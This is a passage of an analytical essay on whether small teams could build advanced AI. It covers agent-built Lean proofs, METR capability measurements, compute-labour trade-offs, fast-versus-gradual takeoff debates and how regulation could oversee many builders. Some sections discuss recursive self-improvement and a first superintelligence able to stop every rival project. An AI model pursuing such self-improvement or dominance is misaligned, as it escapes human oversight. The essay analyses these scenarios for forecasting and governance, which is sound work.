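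But one researcher and some agents would not have been enough. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory at Columbia University, explains that they succeeded after he switched to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with three other people to organise such work. The agents also followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof.

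The second project was larger. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists four core contributors and 27 others, so the team was small. If all 31 worked every day, they put in about two years of labour in total, not counting any time they had spent building their agent system.

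This kind of work is changing quickly. A third group, of six people mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used agents to formalise four important theorems from the same classification between January and August 2026. One of the four had previously taken 15 people six years, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). In October, Axiom announced that it had formalised the whole classification.

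| Project | People | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 researcher, plus 3 others who helped build the platform | 11 days | 13 million |
| Whole classification | 31 | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Four theorems from the classification | 6 | about 7 months | 994,000 |

### Why the work could be divided

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and an agent needs only the statement to use the theorem. Prove2Me kept the two in separate files, along with a map of which theorems depended on which. One agent could therefore assume a theorem and build on it while another was still trying to prove it. A failed attempt didn't affect the rest of the project, and Lean verified successful proofs automatically, so nobody had to read them. Axiom similarly divided its project into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*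 (2026).

This avoids the main burden of combining modules. In the earlier example of fifty modules, the builders had to recheck 49 pairings whenever they revised a module. Replacing a proof with another proof of the same statement requires no rechecking elsewhere, however much the two differ.

Some of the work still has to happen in order. The Tsinghua group's proof network for one theorem contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies is 458 layers deep. If every statement took equally long to prove, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one (30,298 ÷ 458). In practice, the group found that running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster.

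Lean also can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend. That is a small problem in mathematics, where experts can inspect the most important definitions, but it would be a large one for a system like Cyc. Axiom's library contains 2.05 million declarations, which would have taken about 137 person-years at the pace of Cyc's staff. Declarations and Cyc's assertions are not really comparable, but agents could clearly write everyday assertions much faster than people did. However, no program could confirm an assertion such as "people can usually see someone's nose but not their heart." A person or a second model would have to check each one, and the second model might share the first one's mistakes.

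Building an AI involves some jobs that are as easy to check as a proof and others that are much harder:

| Job | How to tell whether it worked | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Time it and compare the results | Minutes on one machine |
| Improving how a small model learns | Measure its loss on new text | Minutes or hours |
| Finding out whether an improvement works at full scale | Train a large model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars |
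| Finding data that teaches a new ability | Test the ability | Someone must first design a good test |
| Choosing a line of research | See where it leads | Often years |

Agents have done well at the first two. They can also write large programs when someone has specified exactly what the program should do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. A browser has to display existing web pages and a compiler has to translate existing programs, so the agents could use those pages and programs to find their errors. Nobody has tests that good for a kind of AI that hasn't been discovered yet.

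### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the typical time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although the agent usually finishes sooner.

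Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

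Agents can complete projects much longer than their time horizon if someone can divide the project into short enough pieces and check each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task has to be one piece of work that nobody can easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not by itself rule out a project as large as the classification of finite simple groups.

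*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. However, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

Models did much less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

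Real research is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A small team can probably expect horizons closer to the companies', since much of its work will also depend on context that is hard to write down.

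### Agents that improve training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, published a program called autoresearch that lets an agent improve training code without supervision. The agent edits the code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures its loss. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen, and otherwise undoes it and tries something else.

Karpathy left an agent working on nanochat in this way for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped on a larger model, where together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 0.6% per change on average. The gains are small, but Karpathy is an expert who had already spent a long time tuning the program, and he didn't have to run any of the 700 experiments himself.

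If progress depends on collecting many small improvements, AI agents help a small team by letting it collect them without hiring hundreds of people. They also help everyone else, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many chips can run a thousand times as many agent loops, on larger models.

Better agents also make human researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8×. This was only a pilot study, and success on its task was easy to measure by timing the script.

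### How research depends on labour and compute

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so ten times as much labour does not necessarily produce ten times as many improvements. Economists describe this kind of relationship with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research output, here the rate at which a laboratory finds improvements. L is labour from people and agents, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average and then raises the result to the reciprocal power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is well above 1, researchers with few chips can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is well below 1, extra researchers soon have no useful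 work to do while they wait for results.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a laboratory gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. If they substitute well, with σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and

R = (½ × √10 + ½)² ≈ 4.3

If they substitute badly, with σ = ½, then ρ = −1 and

R = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½) ≈ 1.8

The difference grows as labour becomes more plentiful. The middle column shows the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), where output with equal weights is the square root of L × C.

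| Labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 32× | 2.0× |

In the last column, no amount of AI labour can more than double the output. In the first, a team with a fixed set of chips could make a great deal of progress by adding agents, provided it also had the compute to run them.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got two conflicting results. When they used total research compute, σ was about 2.6, so labour and compute were good substitutes. When they accounted for the fact that experiments on the scale of the leading models need more compute every year, σ was about zero, so extra labour would be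 nearly useless without extra compute. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Scale-dependent improvements are a reason to favour the second result, but four companies over ten years provide little data, and people did nearly all of the research in those years.

Newer evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration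 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labour this acceleration might imply. Training compute would have kept growing anyway, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If compute and better methods had previously contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's range for this speed-up in methods is two to three times. Assuming σ = 1, labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12.

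Cotra's answer depends on the assumed σ. To triple research output with the same experiment compute, a laboratory would need about six times the labour if σ = 2 and nine times if σ = 1. If σ = ½, no amount would be enough. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, the most pessimistic view of compute bottlenecks is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion but warns that the bottleneck may still appear later. He also thinks some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, in which case AI labour accounts for less than the full acceleration.

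### What agents change for a small team

Agents save the most time on the designs that need the most engineering. If agents made everyone on a twenty-person team ten times as productive, the team would save 90 years on a hand-built system that would otherwise take 2,000 person-years, but only 16 months on a new kind of AI that would otherwise take 30 person-years.

This makes hand-built designs more practical but not much more attractive. A team that uses LLM agents to enter common sense already has a program with a great deal of it, so to be worth building, the finished system would have to do something the LLM can't. The agents might be more useful for Clune's problem of combining modules. At a day each, the 24,500 checks in the earlier example came to more than 110 person-years. A hundred agents that took an hour per check would finish in about ten days. But they would need an automatic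 test of whether two modules work well together, and if the complete system still performed badly, they might be as unsure as Clune's engineers about which part to change.

Large laboratories have the same agents, and often better ones. They use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, and they can run far more copies. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute on their agents as ordinary users do. In the production function, a team with a hundredth of a rival's labour and a hundredth of its compute does a hundredth of the research, whatever the value of σ. Agents can therefore make a small team much faster without helping it catch up with large laboratories.

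The advantage matters less for a job with a fixed endpoint. Peng's agents used an internal model only about as good as the public Claude Fable 5.1. In another experiment that Anthropic describes, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise a well-known theorem about writing odd numbers as the sum of three primes. A team that wants to rebuild a published AI design may likewise need no better agents than it can buy, because it doesn't have to finish before anyone else. The advantage still matters if a team wants to be first, since it would be competing with laboratories that have more resources.

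### Could LLM agents find the next design?

Byrnes's 2025 comparison of LLMs to search engines and software libraries now looks much too modest. Agents run hundreds of experiments unattended, and they may have doubled the pace of progress at one leading laboratory. They can also contribute to discoveries. While working on the classification, Axiom's agents found that an important step in a 1986 proof was false. Axiom then worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

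Byrnes could reply that all of this happened within established methods. Nanochat was still a Transformer after the agent's 20 improvements, and the new theorem built on a theory from 1976. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. None of this shows that agents can come up with a fundamentally different way to learn.

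An automatic loop like Karpathy's could even make such a discovery less likely, because it keeps a change only if the loss falls within five minutes. A new learning algorithm would have to compete with a Transformer that thousands of people have improved for nine years, and its first version would probably lose. Even the Transformer had only a small advantage over older networks when the models were small. To find something really new, an agent would have to recognise a promising idea despite its bad results and keep working on it. METR's tests suggest that agents are weakest at this sort of judgement.

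Byrnes's other predictions make the search look easier, though. He expects that ten H100s could train brain-like AGI. If so, agents could test a very large number of candidates at full size, and a candidate that learned an unfamiliar skill from very little experience would be easy to recognise. Someone who is more certain that the next design will take little compute to train should therefore be less confident that only people can find it.

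For now, people could plausibly choose which unusual ideas to pursue while agents write and test thousands of versions of each. This suits a small team with one good idea that the large laboratories are ignoring. If agents also learn to choose ideas well, the laboratories could investigate all the unusual ideas at once, and the team would lose most of its advantage.

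## When advanced AI would arrive, and how suddenly

If advanced AI needs thousands of engineers and billions of dollars of chips, outsiders can see it coming by counting the chips, following the spending, testing each new model and extending the trend. If it needs one missing insight, they have no such basis for a forecast. Researchers could be one idea away for thirty years without knowing it, and little work might remain once somebody had the idea.

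When advanced AI arrives and how suddenly it arrives are separate questions. It could arrive soon but gradually, or it could arrive in 2050 over a single month.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple relation for the speed of a takeoff, which *Foom & Doom 1* uses to explain how two groups can both expect a fast one for opposite reasons:

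rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and AIs put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Nobody has units for either, so their relation to the rate of improvement is only qualitative, but invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that an effort of 100 and a difficulty of 100 give one step of improvement a year. If the effort rises to 10,000 while the difficulty rises to 1,000, the rate becomes ten steps a year. If the effort stays at 100 and the difficulty falls to 10, the rate is also ten steps a year. A small team could never supply the effort in the first case, but it could in the second.

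*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the first route. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind its takeoff in *Takeoff Forecast*. They start from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They estimate how long people alone would need to get from there to superintelligence with a fixed supply of compute, and how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes equal steps of progress within a row raise the speed-up by the same percentage.

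| Stage | Time for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5× to 25× | 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 2 months |

More than a century of work is compressed into less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives about a year, with wide error margins. Their 80% interval for the 95-year stage runs from 2.4 to a million years, and they say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

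Byrnes writes that *AI 2027* puts millions of person-years of research between the first impressive AI and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap in calendar years, so Byrnes appears to have converted the figure himself. It is far too high if it covers only human labour, since a thousand people working for 118 years would put in 118,000 person-years. But it is reasonable if it includes AI labour. A company with superhuman coders can, by definition, run 30 agents for each of its researchers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. With a thousand researchers, that is equivalent to 900,000 workers, who could put in a million person-years in little more than a year.

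### Byrnes's case for a sudden rise

Byrnes expects the second route. He argues that if intelligence has a simple core, AI will be easy to improve once somebody finds that core, so takeoff will be sharp even if nobody works any harder. He guesses that a new kind of AI will need 0 to 30 more person-years of research to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, and that this will take 0 to 2 years; the upper figures are equivalent to fifteen people working for two years.

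Byrnes counts the 30 person-years from when the new AI first does something impressive that looks like a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Before then, it might have a few paying users and some enthusiasts but be ignored by most people, as probabilistic programming is today. LLMs have made this starting point harder to reach, because a new method that only matched a chatbot would attract little attention or money. The 30 person-years therefore leave out most of the work, and the obscure stage before them could last for decades.

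Byrnes thinks the early part will be the hard part because brain-like AGI won't learn by imitation the way LLMs do. An LLM that has seen people say something in a certain context will say it in similar contexts, which makes it useful early. But Byrnes thinks imitation runs into difficulty beyond what people already know. A person who hears something she doesn't understand has to work out what it means. Children who grew up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language have even invented one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

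On this view, a brain-like AI that does valuable intellectual work has already learned to figure things out for itself. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep it from becoming superintelligent but wouldn't have stopped it earlier. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it, combine what the copies learned, and make it more curious about ideas and less interested in status. If they got stuck, they could look for help in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

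The low end of Byrnes's range is zero because a single training run might pass both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. He expects a run from a random start to adult level to take a couple of weeks. A person takes about twenty years, so the AI would have to learn roughly 500 times faster. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of "100+-fold", and at exactly 100 each run would last ten weeks. Ten runs in a row would take nearly the whole two years, so his upper limit requires either few full runs or enough chips to do several at once.

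The resulting superintelligence would still have to learn new subjects. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency, which its training had never covered. It would spend a day reading and experimenting, equivalent to months or years of human study, and would then understand the subject better than any expert. It could also improve its own design, but Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized this, because an AI good enough at AI research to do so would already be good at nearly everything else.

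He also expects hardly anyone to use the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. It would be so cheap to develop that its makers wouldn't need customers, and engineers could spend their time making it much better instead of preparing it for sale. So the rest of the world wouldn't get an early warning from widespread automation.

In June 2025, Byrnes said this AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. He points out that getting from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 took only five years, and that the next method might not have to wait for huge data centres to be built or a large workforce to be trained. He doubts it will arrive sooner because of his own sense of how far researchers have got. He stresses that nobody knows, and that it could take longer than 25 years.

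### The case for weaker versions first

Christiano set out the best-known argument for gradual change in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will put it to work. He predicted that the world economy would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

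Developers can use the advantages on Byrnes's list, such as speed, size and copying, before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever the system does badly. A system that is only a mediocre researcher could be very valuable if it ran as ten thousand fast copies.

Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something slowed it down. This obstacle would have to allow the AI to do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one that would. His failure to think of one is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has seen the algorithm and its problems may be hard to guess.

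In his comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says he expects early versions to be inefficient, and suggests that this could be the obstacle because only somebody with a big cluster could use them. He doubts that a simple core would shorten the work of making them efficient, since LLMs also have a fairly simple core and took many years to develop.

Byrnes thinks that mixing the new method with imitation, as Greenblatt expects developers to do, would do harm. He argues that if Alice's brain made her repeat whatever Bob said, she would understand less. Greenblatt answers that engineers could find some use for human text even if the brain doesn't learn from it in this way. This seems right, since developers routinely combine methods that don't occur together in nature. Byrnes can still argue more narrowly that if the mixture does no better than an LLM, his count of person-years hasn't started.

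Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on about twenty innovations. Evolution works by small changes, so each one probably helped on its own. If so, developers could reach an early AGI with a few of them and then need years to find the rest. A third reader pointed out that people don't have to find the parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes thinks an AI with important pieces missing would fail to do anything impressive, so most of the twenty discoveries would come before his count begins.

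### What the game of Go suggests

Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero implies that the step from human level to far beyond it will be small. Greenblatt based his larger estimate of that step on the program's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about that of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above that of the best, while the total compute used grew less than threefold. He thinks this makes progress look too easy, partly because a larger version that trained for longer seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels.

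He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above. If ten times as much compute raises skill by 2.2 to 3.7 standard deviations, going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. At that rate, going 3 standard deviations beyond them would take about 300 times as much compute.

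How quickly developers could get 300 times as much compute depends on how much they start with. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the first human-level system already used one of the world's largest clusters, getting 30 times as much compute would take about two years at that rate, and 300 times about three and a half, unless better methods reduced the need. But if the system used ten H100s, its developers would need 3,000, which a team with good investors could rent. The disagreement about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive is therefore largely about how much compute the first version will use.

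Byrnes also compares LLMs to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new AI he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, LLMs would do a large share of human work before the new method appeared, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing power to outperform the best people. That would still be fast, but a small team would not be surprising an unprepared world.

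Go may also be a poor guide because its rules never change and a program can play millions of games against itself. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) made a similar objection and expected progress in messier fields to be much slower at first. Byrnes replied that he had used Go in the essay only to explain how LLMs learn.

### Observations that would separate the views

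A lack of impressive brain-like AI today tells us little. Byrnes expects to see none until shortly before superintelligence, and someone who thinks there is no simple core expects to see none either. The two sides differ more clearly about what will happen once a new method starts to work:

| What to look at | If Byrnes is right | If Christiano and Greenblatt are right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the new method to LLMs | Little or no benefit | Better LLMs, and money for further work |
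| Chips behind the first impressive results | Perhaps ten | A large cluster |
| Work from there to superintelligence | At most about 30 person-years | Much more |
| The world economy beforehand | Much as usual | Very fast growth |

Only the case in the first row is likely to give much warning. If a learning method borrowed from the brain improved LLMs a little each year, that would be good evidence for gradual change.

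Results from LLMs can also test Byrnes's starting assumption. In the discussion of his 2026 essay, he still says that people can figure things out over long periods in a way LLMs never will. His example is mathematics, where people took about 200 years to build number theory up to the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that takes years to learn. AlphaZero likewise surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. By contrast, he says, mathematicians who know the background can quickly understand the new results they get from LLMs. He would therefore have to change his mind if LLMs invented a field of interlocking new ideas that took experts years to learn. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is a harder case for him because it is difficult to absorb. But by Nuccio's account it draws on most of the number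 theory of the last fifty years, so it seems to extend an existing field rather than found a new one.

### Forecasts that extend the trend

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

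The group's main reason was METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. The group takes this estimate to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. The superhuman researcher would arrive in late 2027 if the trend in how much Anthropic has automated continues, and in mid-2028 if the trend in staff reports of how much AI helps them continues. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7× speed-up, gives February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from one company.

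AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecasts. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents were improving faster than he had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work three times as fast with AI, the gain is two (three minus one), and the method extrapolates from how long this gain takes to double. Forecasts can therefore shift by years within twelve months even when there is a trend to extrapolate.

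All these forecasts assume that progress takes enormous effort and that AI will supply more and more of it. They could be wrong if progress depends on an insight that nobody has had yet. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. They guessed that people would need about five years to solve it without AI's help.

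*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts from other groups that are more than twenty years apart. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panelists may disagree about whether the remaining work is engineering or discovery.

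Recent experience is a reason to give the panel's date somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Skilled forecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. But these forecasts were about how fast LLMs improve, so their track record is weak evidence about when somebody will make a discovery.

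### Putting a date on a discovery

Someone who thinks LLMs lack something essential can still make a rough estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which Scott Alexander wrote in May 2026, uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. If the last advance of a certain size came *a* years ago, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*). The chance is one half when *t* equals *a*, and three quarters when *t* is a third of *a*. The first two rows below use Alexander's examples, and the third applies the same rule to an older advance on his list:

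| An advance as large as | Last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends mostly on which row applies, and nobody knows how large the missing advance is. Alexander thinks the rule may be too slow, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. He also doubts that a missing insight would interrupt the trend for long. He expects that if LLMs stopped improving, companies would try the new methods already available, run the best one on their existing chips, and continue from where LLMs had stopped, at about the same rate. That might well happen if the new method needs a lot of compute. Byrnes expects it to need very little,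 so he sees no reason for the old rate to continue.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if LLMs stall, there is no good reason to expect a replacement within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another reader replied that researchers can now afford many experiments that each use as much compute as a brain does in a lifetime, and estimated that each would cost about $200,000. This second reader still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if LLM progress stalls.

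Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is close to the middle half of the first row, 3 to 27 years, although the rule uses no neuroscience. His knowledge of the brain may therefore have added little to his estimate of the date.

The two kinds of forecast also affect each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman AI researcher to make progress 25 times as fast as people working without AI. If that speed-up also applied to discoveries, an insight that would take people twenty years could take about ten months. Large laboratories would then probably find it first, because they would have the superhuman researchers.

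## Who could be watched or stopped

Governments can more easily watch or stop work on advanced AI if a few large laboratories are doing it, because they know where those laboratories are. If small teams could build it cheaply, governments would first have to find them, and there might be thousands.

### How risk grows with the number of builders

Suppose that each group able to build advanced AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and that what happens at one group has no effect on the others. Each group then has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely, so for *n* groups:

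chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.99^n

| Groups | Combined chance if each has a 1% risk | Combined chance if each has a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If every group becomes ten times as careful, the benefit disappears once there are ten times as many groups.

The groups would probably not be independent, though, because groups that copy the same published method also copy its flaws. If the only danger were a flaw they all shared, the combined chance for a hundred groups would stay at 1%, the same as for one group. But if each group had a 0.5% risk of its own and they all shared another 0.5%, the combined chance for a hundred groups would still be about 40%.

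Competition can raise the risk, since groups that fear losing a race may skip tests. If a hundred groups each doubled an independent risk of failure from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 63% to 87%.

A sudden takeoff would change the calculation more, because the first superintelligence might be able to stop every other project, and then only the first group's mistakes would matter. Having many groups could still be dangerous, because the winner might well have saved time by neglecting safety. The number of builders therefore matters under all of these assumptions except a completely shared risk, although the 63% figure is not a forecast.

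### Controls that depend on size

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs roughly $14 million to $22 million, so the rule can apply to a small team with rich investors.

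Officials need to know how much compute a model took, and developers often don't publish this. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but might be above it. For some of these models, it had to estimate the compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

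Some strong models also fall below the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and describes the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. The European Commission can designate smaller models individually, but only if it knows about them. The Act also exempts research on a model before it goes on the market, so these rules might never apply to a team that never released anything.

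Chip controls apply earlier, when a developer tries to get the hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, which is why Nvidia made the slower H800 for China. Some researchers also want governments to track where chips go after they are sold. Tracking is practical for large clusters. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

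The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, applies only to the companies that signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The one-page document asks for four layers of safety checks, some of them by outside evaluators and independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had no penalties or timetable and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

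The timetable came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, with Musk's SpaceX now in the place of xAI, agreed to these dates:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
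| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is complying | January 2027 |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which they must finish.

Here is how these controls apply to the four feats a small team might attempt:

| Control | Discovering the key idea | Building the system first | Copying it | Few people with billions of dollars |
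|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Missed | Caught if training exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the developer releases the model in the EU | Caught less often as the compute needed falls | Caught once the model is on the EU market |
| Chip controls and tracking | Missed | Caught if it takes thousands of chips | Caught less often as the compute needed falls | Caught in most cases |
| White House Accord | Missed, unless a signatory makes the discovery | Covered only if the builder is a signatory | Missed, unless the copier is a signatory | Missed, unless the team signs |

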